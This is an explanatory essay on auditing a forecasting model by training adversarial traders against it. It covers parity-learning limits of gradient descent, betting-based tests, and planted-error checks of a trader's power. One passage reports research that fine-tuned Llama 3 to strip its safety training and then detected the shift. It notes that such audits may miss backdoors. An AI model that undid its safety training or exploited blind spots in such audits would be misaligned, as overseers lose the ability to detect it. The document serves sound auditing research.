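A little noise makes the parity problem hard for every known method. Suppose one answer in ten is flipped. A trader that knows the subset still earns an average of 40 cents a share, but a single wrong equation makes Gaussian elimination fail. The trader could pick 100 settled statements at random, solve for the subset as if all the answers were right, and try again if the solution fails. This would take about 130,000 attempts, which is easy for a computer. With 1,000 bits instead of 100, it would take more than $10^{46}$. Faster methods exist, but nobody has published an efficient one.

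An exploit that no feasible method can find poses little danger to the predictor, unless an opponent already knows the subset, perhaps because they wrote the questions. The version without noise is more worrying in practice, because gradient descent misses an exploit that a rival with a different algorithm could find almost at once.

Cryptographers rely on the noisy problem being hard. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this a foundational assumption in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, and it is still unknown whether it follows from worst-case assumptions about computation. Some other assumptions of this sort have recently failed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time, was refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Hardness results that depend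 on it have lost their support.

Hardness results are also often based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, but no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, describes a faster attack by ordinary computers on some structured problems. The attack uses a theorem from work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and is far from practical. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have further unpublished findings. The gradient bound for parities does not depend on any of these hardness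 assumptions.

### Profits that training doesn't see

Even when the gradient leads towards a profitable strategy, features of the market such as late settlement can hide the profit. Suppose a trader knows the hidden subset and trades one share a day, but each statement takes 1,000 days to settle. If training scores the trader by its lowest net worth across plausible worlds, every unsettled share counts as a loss of 50 cents. After 1,000 days, the score is $-500$ dollars. It then rises by 50 cents a day and reaches zero on day 2,000. In any shorter run, a trader that is always right scores worse than one that never trades. Counting only settled bets removes the penalty, but then training gets no feedback for the first 1,000 days.

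Training is also harder when the predictor adapts to the trader. If the predictor sees each order before it sets the price, no strategy makes money, so comparing strategies by their winnings over whole runs barely distinguishes them. The trainer has to calculate what a slightly different order would have earned at the price already set. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time and the price is 50 cents, a slightly larger order would have gained an average of 20 cents per extra share. Once the price reaches 70 cents, that gain disappears, along with the training signal that maintained the trader's skill.

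If both sides learn by gradient steps, they may never settle down. Suppose a type of share is worth $q$ on average, the price is $p$, and the trader orders $T$ shares, for an average gain of $T(q-p)$. The trader adjusts $T$ to increase this gain while the predictor adjusts $p$ to reduce it. With steps of size $\eta$ taken at the same time, the new values are

$$T'=T+\eta(q-p),\qquad p'=p+\eta T,$$

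and multiplying out gives

$$T'^2+(q-p')^2=(1+\eta^2)\bigl(T^2+(q-p)^2\bigr).$$

The correct outcome is $p=q$ with no trade ($T=0$), but from any other starting point the pair $(p,T)$ moves further from it with every step. The price swings above and below $q$ in widening cycles until it reaches a limit on prices or stakes. The trader makes money in about half of each cycle and loses money in the other half, so whether it is failing to profit when the run ends depends on where in the cycle the run stops. A penalty for inaccurate forecasts, like the one in Dragonevskiy's experiment, would damp the swings.

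Larger networks can cycle through whole strategies. Suppose the trader learns to exploit one pattern and the predictor corrects its prices. The trader then moves on to a second pattern, and training overwrites the weights that recognised the first. Unless the predictor also trains on the true answers, its prices on the first pattern can then drift back to their old values. By the end of training, the trader may be unable to exploit a mistake that it exploited easily a million steps earlier.

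### Keeping every strategy in play

TradingFirm can't forget in this way, because a trader keeps its weight once it joins, whether or not it has ever made money. The program for Gaussian elimination is already somewhere on the list of traders, so nobody has to discover it by small improvements. If the price of the parity statements fell back to 50 cents years later, that trader would still be there to profit, though the drawback of this approach is that the list is long.

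*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) states a similar requirement directly for an agent that makes decisions. In each round the agent chooses one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1, without learning what reward the other options would have given. It uses a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The designer can choose any set, and the paper's examples include all three-layer neural networks and all eight-megabyte computer programs.

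The agent also announces an estimate of its own reward, and in the long run its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. The second half of the criterion concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. The agent has to test such a hypothesis infinitely often by following its advice. If $M$ is the set of test rounds, $r_t$ the reward in round $t$ and $h_t$ the promise, the hypothesis has a record of

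$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

and this must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

In the parity example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each statement that it correctly calls true or false. The hypothesis that uses the hidden subset promises 1 every time, and its recommendations always earn 1, so its record never drops below zero. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times and must end up right in almost every round, even though every similar hypothesis fails.

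Oesterheld and colleagues meet the criterion with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance each round, even if it has no wealth left. Each hypothesis's allowances must sum to infinity, while the average total paid per round must tend to zero. A hypothesis that never won would eventually save enough to bid its full promise, so one that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate can't be shut out forever. The agent needs no fixed point, and running the auction takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses.

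"Eventually" can be a long time here too. In the paper's example of an allowance, hypothesis number $i$ receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$, so the tenth hypothesis would need about $10^{43}$ rounds to save up one unit. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ also meets the conditions and shortens the wait to about 2,600 rounds. But it raises the limit on how far the agent may overestimate its rewards, averaged over the first 10,000 rounds, from 0.002 to 0.03. The waiting times and the second allowance are illustrations and don't come from the paper. Exploring earlier also means that the agent follows more bad advice.

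A trader's trainer has an easier job than this agent in one respect, because prices and outcomes are public and the trainer can calculate what any strategy would have earned in the past without placing its bets. But each strategy requires its own calculation, and gradient descent does this only for strategies whose weights are close to the current ones.

### Restarts and populations

The easiest remedy is to train the trader again from new random weights. This helps when a run gets stuck through bad luck, as seems to have happened to some of the adversaries in the Go experiments. It doesn't help with parities. With random starting weights, all 100 positions are equivalent, so if training fails for a randomly chosen subset, it also fails for a typical fixed subset, as Abbe and Sandon explain. Each restart is like guessing one of $2^{100}$ possible subsets. Choosing the starting weights deliberately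 can matter a great deal, and *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) calls this choice crucial for parities that involve many positions.

Keeping old traders is a better answer to forgetting. Kearns and colleagues treat fair learning as a game between a learner and an auditor, which closely resembles training a predictor against a trader. In the version they ran on real data, each side responds to the average of everything the other has done so far, a method called fictitious play. The auditor's past complaints therefore keep some influence on the learner. They prove that this method approaches an equilibrium, but they don't prove how quickly. For a second version, in which the learner adds random perturbations to the past record before responding, they prove that a polynomial number of rounds is enough to get close to one.

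Policy-space response oracles, a family of methods for training game-playing programs, extend the idea. Each round trains a new player against a weighted mixture of all earlier players, adds it to the population and recalculates the weights. In a market, this would produce a growing collection of traders, and the predictor would have to avoid losing to any of them.

But the proofs of Kearns and colleagues assume an oracle that always finds the best response. If the oracle is gradient descent, every new trader faces the same flat optimization landscape, so 10,000 traders will miss the hidden parity just as one does.

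### Giving the trader a better way to search

Training can succeed where it would otherwise fail if the trader gets credit for intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this with sets of small pictures, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The network had to compute the parity of the slopes. When they trained it only on the final answer, learning slowed sharply as the number of pictures grew, until they saw no progress. When they also trained one part of the network to recognise the slope in each picture, it learned far faster. They gave the first method 20,000 training iterations and the second only 2,500. But developers can help a trader this way only if they already know which intermediate steps lead to the profit.

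The trader could also learn a method instead of a single rule. It could take the settled statements as part of its input and train on many markets, each with its own hidden subset. The successful strategy would then be Gaussian elimination, which is the same in every market. The bound on the gradient concerns a target drawn from a huge set of unrelated rules, so it doesn't settle whether ordinary training would find elimination.

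One could also replace gradient descent with a language model that writes trading programs. A model that proposed a parity pattern could immediately write the few dozen lines of code for Gaussian elimination, and testing the program against past prices would take less than a second. This looks like the most promising way to find exploits of this type, because it searches for short programs and doesn't need a gradient. But it depends on the model proposing the right kind of pattern, and there seems to be no published test of program-writing traders against such a predictor. A failed search would be evidence only against the strategies the model is likely to propose, and that class is hard to describe.

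In principle, gradient descent can do all this by itself. Abbe and Sandon prove that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a family of rules from a polynomial number of examples, then a polynomial-size network trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn it almost as accurately. The network's starting weights don't depend on which rule is true, and they take only polynomial time to compute. Such a network learns parities with almost perfect accuracy.

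The construction uses the network as a computer. The starting weights encode a circuit for the learning algorithm, and each training step changes some weights to store information from the latest example and advance the computation. To learn a parity, the network could in effect collect equations and solve them. The result still holds if every step adds a little noise.

The construction has to use examples one at a time. If each step averages the gradient over $m$ examples and adds noise of size $\sigma$, Abbe and Sandon prove that the network's accuracy is at most

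$$\frac12+\frac{J}{\sigma}\Bigl(\frac1m+C\Bigr)^{1/4}.$$

Here $C$ is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn rules, which is $2^{-100}$ for the parities, and $J$ is the total distance that training would move the weights if the answers were random. A single example contains a complete equation, but averaging over many examples cancels nearly everything that distinguishes one subset from another. With $m=1$ the bound rules nothing out, which is consistent with the positive result. Even with a million examples per step, the last factor is still about 1/32, so the theorem doesn't rule out success for ordinary batch sizes.

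Neither theorem covers ordinary training, which uses moderate batches and random starting weights. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that such training fails whenever the target has a negligible average correlation with the functions that randomly weighted networks compute. The experiments with 30-bit parities are consistent with this conjecture.

The positive theorem rules out the argument that gradient descent, as such, can't find a given efficient exploit. But it relies on special starting weights, so it offers little assurance to someone who has trained a standard network. A developer who builds Gaussian elimination into the weights could run it as a program instead. Abbe and Sandon do describe starting weights that cover every learning algorithm within a fixed polynomial limit on examples and time. With these weights, the network would emulate one general algorithm that learns whatever any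 of the others could. That algorithm would presumably have to try programs one after another and take impractically long to reach the useful ones.

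## How much evidence a losing trader provides

Training can miss a profitable bet, so when a trader finishes a run no richer than it began, the prices may be good or the trader may be bad at trading. Statisticians have worked out how much a bettor's balance proves about the odds it faced, but their answer is much clearer when the bettor wins than when it loses.

### Testing by betting

Glenn Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes testing a forecaster by betting against its probabilities. The bettor starts with \$1 and never stakes more than it has. The factor by which the bettor multiplies its money measures the evidence against the forecaster. Shafer thinks a factor of 5 might merit attention and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

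A theorem supports this scale. If the prices are right, every bet is fair, so the bettor's expected wealth stays at \$1 however it bets. Suppose it stops as soon as it reaches \$20, and let $q$ be the chance that it ever does. Its expected wealth is then at least $20q$ dollars in the long run. This can't exceed one dollar, so $q$ is at most 1/20. The general result is Ville's inequality. If $W_t$ is the bettor's wealth after $t$ bets, then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

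$$\Pr\Bigl(\sup_{t\ge0}W_t\ge\tfrac1\alpha\Bigr)\le\alpha.$$

A trader that turns \$1 into \$20 has done something to which the predictor's own probabilities gave a chance of at most 5%.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods built on this result. Their main advantage is that the evidence stays valid no matter when the test stops. An ordinary significance test gives too many false alarms if someone checks the data every day and stops at the first significant result. With these methods, a developer can watch a trader's balance continuously and end the test when it reaches \$20.

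The trader must commit to each bet before the outcome is known, so profits on its training questions don't count. The inequality also applies to only one balance. If a developer trains 20 traders, the chance that at least one reaches \$20 against perfect prices can be as high as 64%, even when their luck is independent. One remedy is to start each trader with five cents and track their combined balance. A single trader must then multiply its money by 400 to bring that balance to \$20 on its own.

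### What a loss rules out

There is no matching inequality for losses. A trader that never trades keeps its dollar however bad the prices are. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) notes that valid betting tests are simple to construct but difficult to give enough power. Power is the probability that a test detects a given error when it is present.

The power can be zero. If the predictor receives each order before setting the price, as MarketMaker does, the trader is certain not to reach \$20, however bad the prices are.

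Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the prices contain a certain error, and a trader then fails to reach \$20. If the trader had a 90% chance of succeeding with the error present, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the error to between 9% and 10%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to between 47% and 49%, which is hardly a change at all. (These figures and the staking example that follows are illustrations and come from none of the papers.)

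A trader can also know about an error and still lose money on it. Suppose a predictor charges 50 cents for shares in events that happen 60% of the time. One trader knows the true frequency and stakes 20% of its wealth on each event. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so its wealth grows on average by

$$0.6\ln1.2+0.4\ln0.8\approx0.0201\ \text{nats}$$

per bet. Reaching \$20 takes $\ln20\approx3.00$ nats, or about 149 bets at that rate. Luck makes the actual number vary, and the chance of having reached \$20 is roughly 60% by the 149th bet and 90% by the 300th.

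A second trader has the same knowledge but stakes 40% of its wealth. Its average growth is

$$0.6\ln1.4+0.4\ln0.6\approx-0.0024\ \text{nats},$$

so its wealth shrinks. After 1,000 bets with 600 wins, the first trader has more than \$500 million and the second has nine cents. A developer who saw only the second balance might conclude that the prices were sound.

In Shafer's analysis, every bet implies an alternative to the predictor's probabilities, the one under which that bet would be best for long-run growth. The bettor's wealth equals the probability this alternative gave the actual outcomes, divided by the probability the predictor gave them. Staking 20% at a price of 50 cents implies a frequency of 60%. Staking 40% implies 70%, which fits the outcomes slightly worse than 50% does. The second trader's loss is therefore evidence that 50% is a better forecast than 70%, but not that 50%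 is right. If a bettor chose a bet on a whim, Shafer takes a low score mainly as a reason to try a rather different bet next time.

The second trader's balance also swings widely on its way down. If it could bet indefinitely, it would have about a 91% chance of reaching \$20. Ville's inequality applies to the highest balance, so a developer may count that peak as evidence even if the trader later loses the money. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) proposes using the reciprocal of the highest balance so far as a p-value, the standard measure of statistical significance, so a peak of \$20 would give a p-value of 5%.

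Small or rare errors take far longer to detect. If the events happen 51% of the time instead of 60%, a trader needs about 15,000 bets even with the best stake. If the 60% events make up only 1% of the questions and all the other prices are right, the first trader needs about 14,900 questions, even if it recognises every one of those events. For a trader that can't recognise them, 50.1% of all the events happen, so its best stake is 0.2% of its wealth and it needs about 1.5 million questions.

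People often bet the wrong amount too. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) describes 61 people who bet on a coin with a 60% chance of heads. Heads came up on 59.6% of the flips, yet 28% of the players went bust. Eighteen of the 61 bet everything on a single flip.

Language models have lost real money in prediction markets, and the cause is similarly hard to identify. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models \$10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. From February 9 the same models also traded on Polymarket, another exchange, where they lost only 1.1% on average. The larger losses on Kalshi are weak evidence that its prices are better, because the models could trade only in 29 fixed series of markets there, while on Polymarket they could search the whole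 exchange and had less time to lose money. Zhang and colleagues also valued each holding at what it would fetch if sold immediately. That is usually less than the purchase price, so a model can lose money on paper even when its forecasts are as good as the market's.

### Networks that learn to bet

Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, trained neural networks to bet. Their tests check whether two sources of data have the same distribution. If they do, every bet is fair. The network bets on each new batch, then trains on all the batches so far to make its wealth grow as fast as possible. Because it bets on a batch before learning from it, the false-alarm rate stays within Ville's limit however badly the network learns.

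Detection depends on the network learning. Pandeva and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any real difference if the network's expected growth after $t$ batches stays above a constant times $\sqrt{\log t/t}$. They call this condition very mild, since the growth may shrink towards zero. But a network that never learns the relevant pattern, as with the hidden parities, doesn't meet it.

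In one experiment by Pandeva and colleagues, the two sources each produced nine clusters of points and differed only in how spread out the clusters were. A network that scored one point at a time was among the best methods tested, but a network that scored pairs, with one point from each source, did poorly. They explain that it searched for correlations between the two points when there were none. A developer who had tried only the second design could easily have concluded that the sources were the same.

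In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), Richter, He and colleagues adapted the method to check whether a language model has changed. They trained Llama 3 further to undo its safety training, producing ten corrupted versions. A network then bet on the toxicity scores of each version's answers and the original's. With 2,000 samples per run and 48 runs per version, the network detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Larger changes took fewer samples to detect. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

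Richter and colleagues also gave the bettor a handicap so that it would profit only from differences above a chosen tolerance. At low tolerances, the test detected all five models that they had trained on unrelated tasks, in all 24 runs of 4,000 samples each. (This result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 88%.) The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached the actual difference. Finding nothing at a low tolerance is good evidence against a broad change in toxicity. They warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which may not appear in general testing.

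*Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like a trader's test of prices. It audited Chronos-2, a neural network that forecasts time series, on the sales of 1,115 shops. For each day, Chronos-2 predicted a level that sales would stay at or below with a given probability, such as 70%. Bettors then wagered on whether sales would stay at or below that level, and a bettor counted as detecting an error if it turned \$1 into \$20. A bettor with no information about the day rarely detected errors in forecasts near the middle of the range. Bettors given information on whether the shop was running a promotion, or whether it was a Saturday, detected errors far more often.

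Antonov and colleagues prove that if the forecasts are calibrated relative to what a bettor knows, no strategy gives that bettor positive expected log wealth. Someone with more information may still profit from the same forecasts. But more information doesn't always speed up detection, because a bettor who has only the most useful fact can succeed before one who has to learn which of many facts matter.

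They also prove a limit on how long detection takes for a bettor that learns how much weight to give each fact. Its regret is the log wealth it has lost compared with the best fixed weights. Suppose some fixed weights guarantee an expected growth of at least $\kappa$ on every bet, by a slightly pessimistic estimate. If regret grows more slowly than the number of bets, the learner is certain to reach \$20 eventually, and the expected number of bets is at most

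$$n+\frac1{2\kappa^2},$$

where $n$ is the point after which $\kappa T/2$ always exceeds $\ln20$ plus the regret after $T$ bets. For the 60% events priced at 50 cents, $\kappa$ is at most 0.0025. The bound is then about 82,000 bets even with no regret, compared with 149 for a trader that knows the frequency. The theorem holds under very general conditions, but it is much too loose for planning a test, so detection rates have to be measured.

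A trader may also stop winning because the errors have changed. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) points out that a falling balance suggests either calibrated forecasts or a new type of miscalibration. A network that has learned to exploit the old errors may need time to find the new ones.

When a test allows few bets, the stake that is best for long-run growth can be too small. Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, consider a bettor who can make only 20 bets, each at 50 cents on an event with a 60% chance. Staking 20% of wealth, which maximises long-run growth, reaches \$20 with a probability of 0.00086. Staking 75% reaches it with a probability of about 0.13, although it would ruin the bettor in a long run. They used reinforcement learning to train a network to choose between half the growth-maximising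 stake, the full growth-maximising stake and the largest stake allowed, and rewarded it only for reaching \$20 in time. On real data with 100 observations per test, the network had the highest detection rate in five cases out of six. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) also replaces long-run growth with a reward that depends on when the bettor reaches its target.

### Planting errors for the trader to find

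The most direct way to measure a trader's power is to plant errors and see whether it finds them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends doing this for attacks on image classifiers by trying each new attack on models that are known to be insecure or built to be so, because it is easy to design an attack that never works on any model.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this advice into a standard test. They applied it to the attacks that the designers of thirteen published defences had used in their own evaluations. For most of the defences, they kept all but the last layer of the classifier and trained a new last layer so that at least one permitted change to each picture would alter the answer. A sound attack should find such a change almost every time, but eleven of the attacks failed the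 test. One found a change for only 4% of the pictures, although every picture had one, because of a mistake in the evaluation code. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the mistake and gave the attack more steps, it succeeded on every picture. Against the original defence, the corrected attack reduced accuracy from the reported 60% to at most 1%.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the evaluation aimed a working attack at the wrong target. In the other, the planted flaws were so easy to find that random changes exposed them more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse.

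A developer could test a trader in a similar way by freezing the predictor and drawing each question's outcome at random, using its price as the probability. All the prices are then right by construction, so a trader should reach \$20 in at most 5% of runs. Antonov and colleagues ran this kind of check with 1,000 simulated series and found false-alarm rates close to 5%.

Next, the developer would change the simulated frequencies for some of the questions, for example by making some events priced at 50 cents happen 60% of the time. Any systematic profit must then come from the planted error. The developer can't simulate the truth of a mathematical statement this way, so for those questions they would have to move the price instead. That is less clean, because the move might accidentally correct an existing error.

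The planted errors should range in size from a few cents to perhaps twenty cents, and from common to rare. Some should depend on a single word in the question and others on a combination of many features. For each kind of error, the developer would train the trader repeatedly from new random weights, with the same budget as in the real test, and record how often it reaches \$20 on new questions. To be 95% confident that the detection rate is above 95%, the developer would need 59 successes in 59 runs. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* displays power as a grid of colours, which would also suit these results.

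For the real test, the developer would train new traders of the same kinds, in several sizes, against the frozen predictor with increasing amounts of computing power. The developer would then plot their gains against size and computing power. If the gains are still rising at the right-hand edge of the plot, a larger trader would probably earn more. Gains that stay at zero while computing power increases a thousandfold are better evidence of good prices than a single failed run, as long as the same kinds of trader found the planted errors. The Go experiments showed that stopping too early can mislead.

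### Why planted errors can mislead

Software researchers have met the same difficulty when testing fuzzers, which look for bugs by running software on huge numbers of inputs. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) explains that artificial bugs may not resemble those people write. They may use odd variable names or do things that don't fit the rest of the program. Designers can then tune a fuzzer to find artificial bugs without making it better at finding real ones, so researchers usually also test fuzzers on real programs.

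Planted mispricings are likely to be easier to find than real ones. The developer plants errors using a rule that somebody could write down. The predictor's own errors survived its training, and a trader trained in much the same way may miss them too. If planted errors are easier to find, their detection rate will overstate the trader's power to detect real ones.

The developer could test the trader on genuine errors by running it against a weaker predictor, such as an earlier version or one whose training left out a whole subject. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests a related check: remove a defence and see whether the attack works on what remains. In a market, that means running the trader against a version of the predictor from before any training against traders. If the trader can't profit even there, its failure against the final version is very little evidence that the final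 version is inexploitable.

### What to report

Shafer recommends stating in advance what a bettor could hope to achieve. His "implied target" is the score the bettor would typically reach if the alternative implied by its bets were true. For the trader that stakes 20% of its wealth, the target is \$20 after 149 bets but only \$1.50 after 20, so the shorter test would be a waste of time. A high target is informative only if the alternative is plausible. The trader that stakes 40% has a target of about \$211,000 after 149 bets, but only because its stakes imply a frequency of 70%.

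A report on a trader that failed to profit would need to include at least the following:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The trader's architecture and inputs | It can't exploit a pattern that it can't represent or see |
| The training method and budget | A longer or different search might have found a profit |
| The number of restarts and of traders, including failed runs | One trader in twenty may reach \$20 by luck |
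| The number and subjects of the questions, and how many have been settled | Rare errors take thousands of questions to detect |
| The order of moves | A predictor that sees each order first can prevent any profit |
| The staking rule, with the highest and final balances | A trader with correct beliefs can lose by staking too much |
| Detection rates for planted errors, and the false-alarm rate | They show which errors the trader would probably have found |

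Suppose such a report describes tests with a ten-cent error planted in 1% of questions. When the error depended on one word, the trader found it in 57 of 60 runs. When it depended on a combination of five features, the trader found it in 2 of 60 runs, no more than false alarms would produce. The trader made no profit against the real prices. A reader could be fairly confident that the real prices contain no one-word error that large and that common, but would have learned almost nothing about errors that depend on five features.
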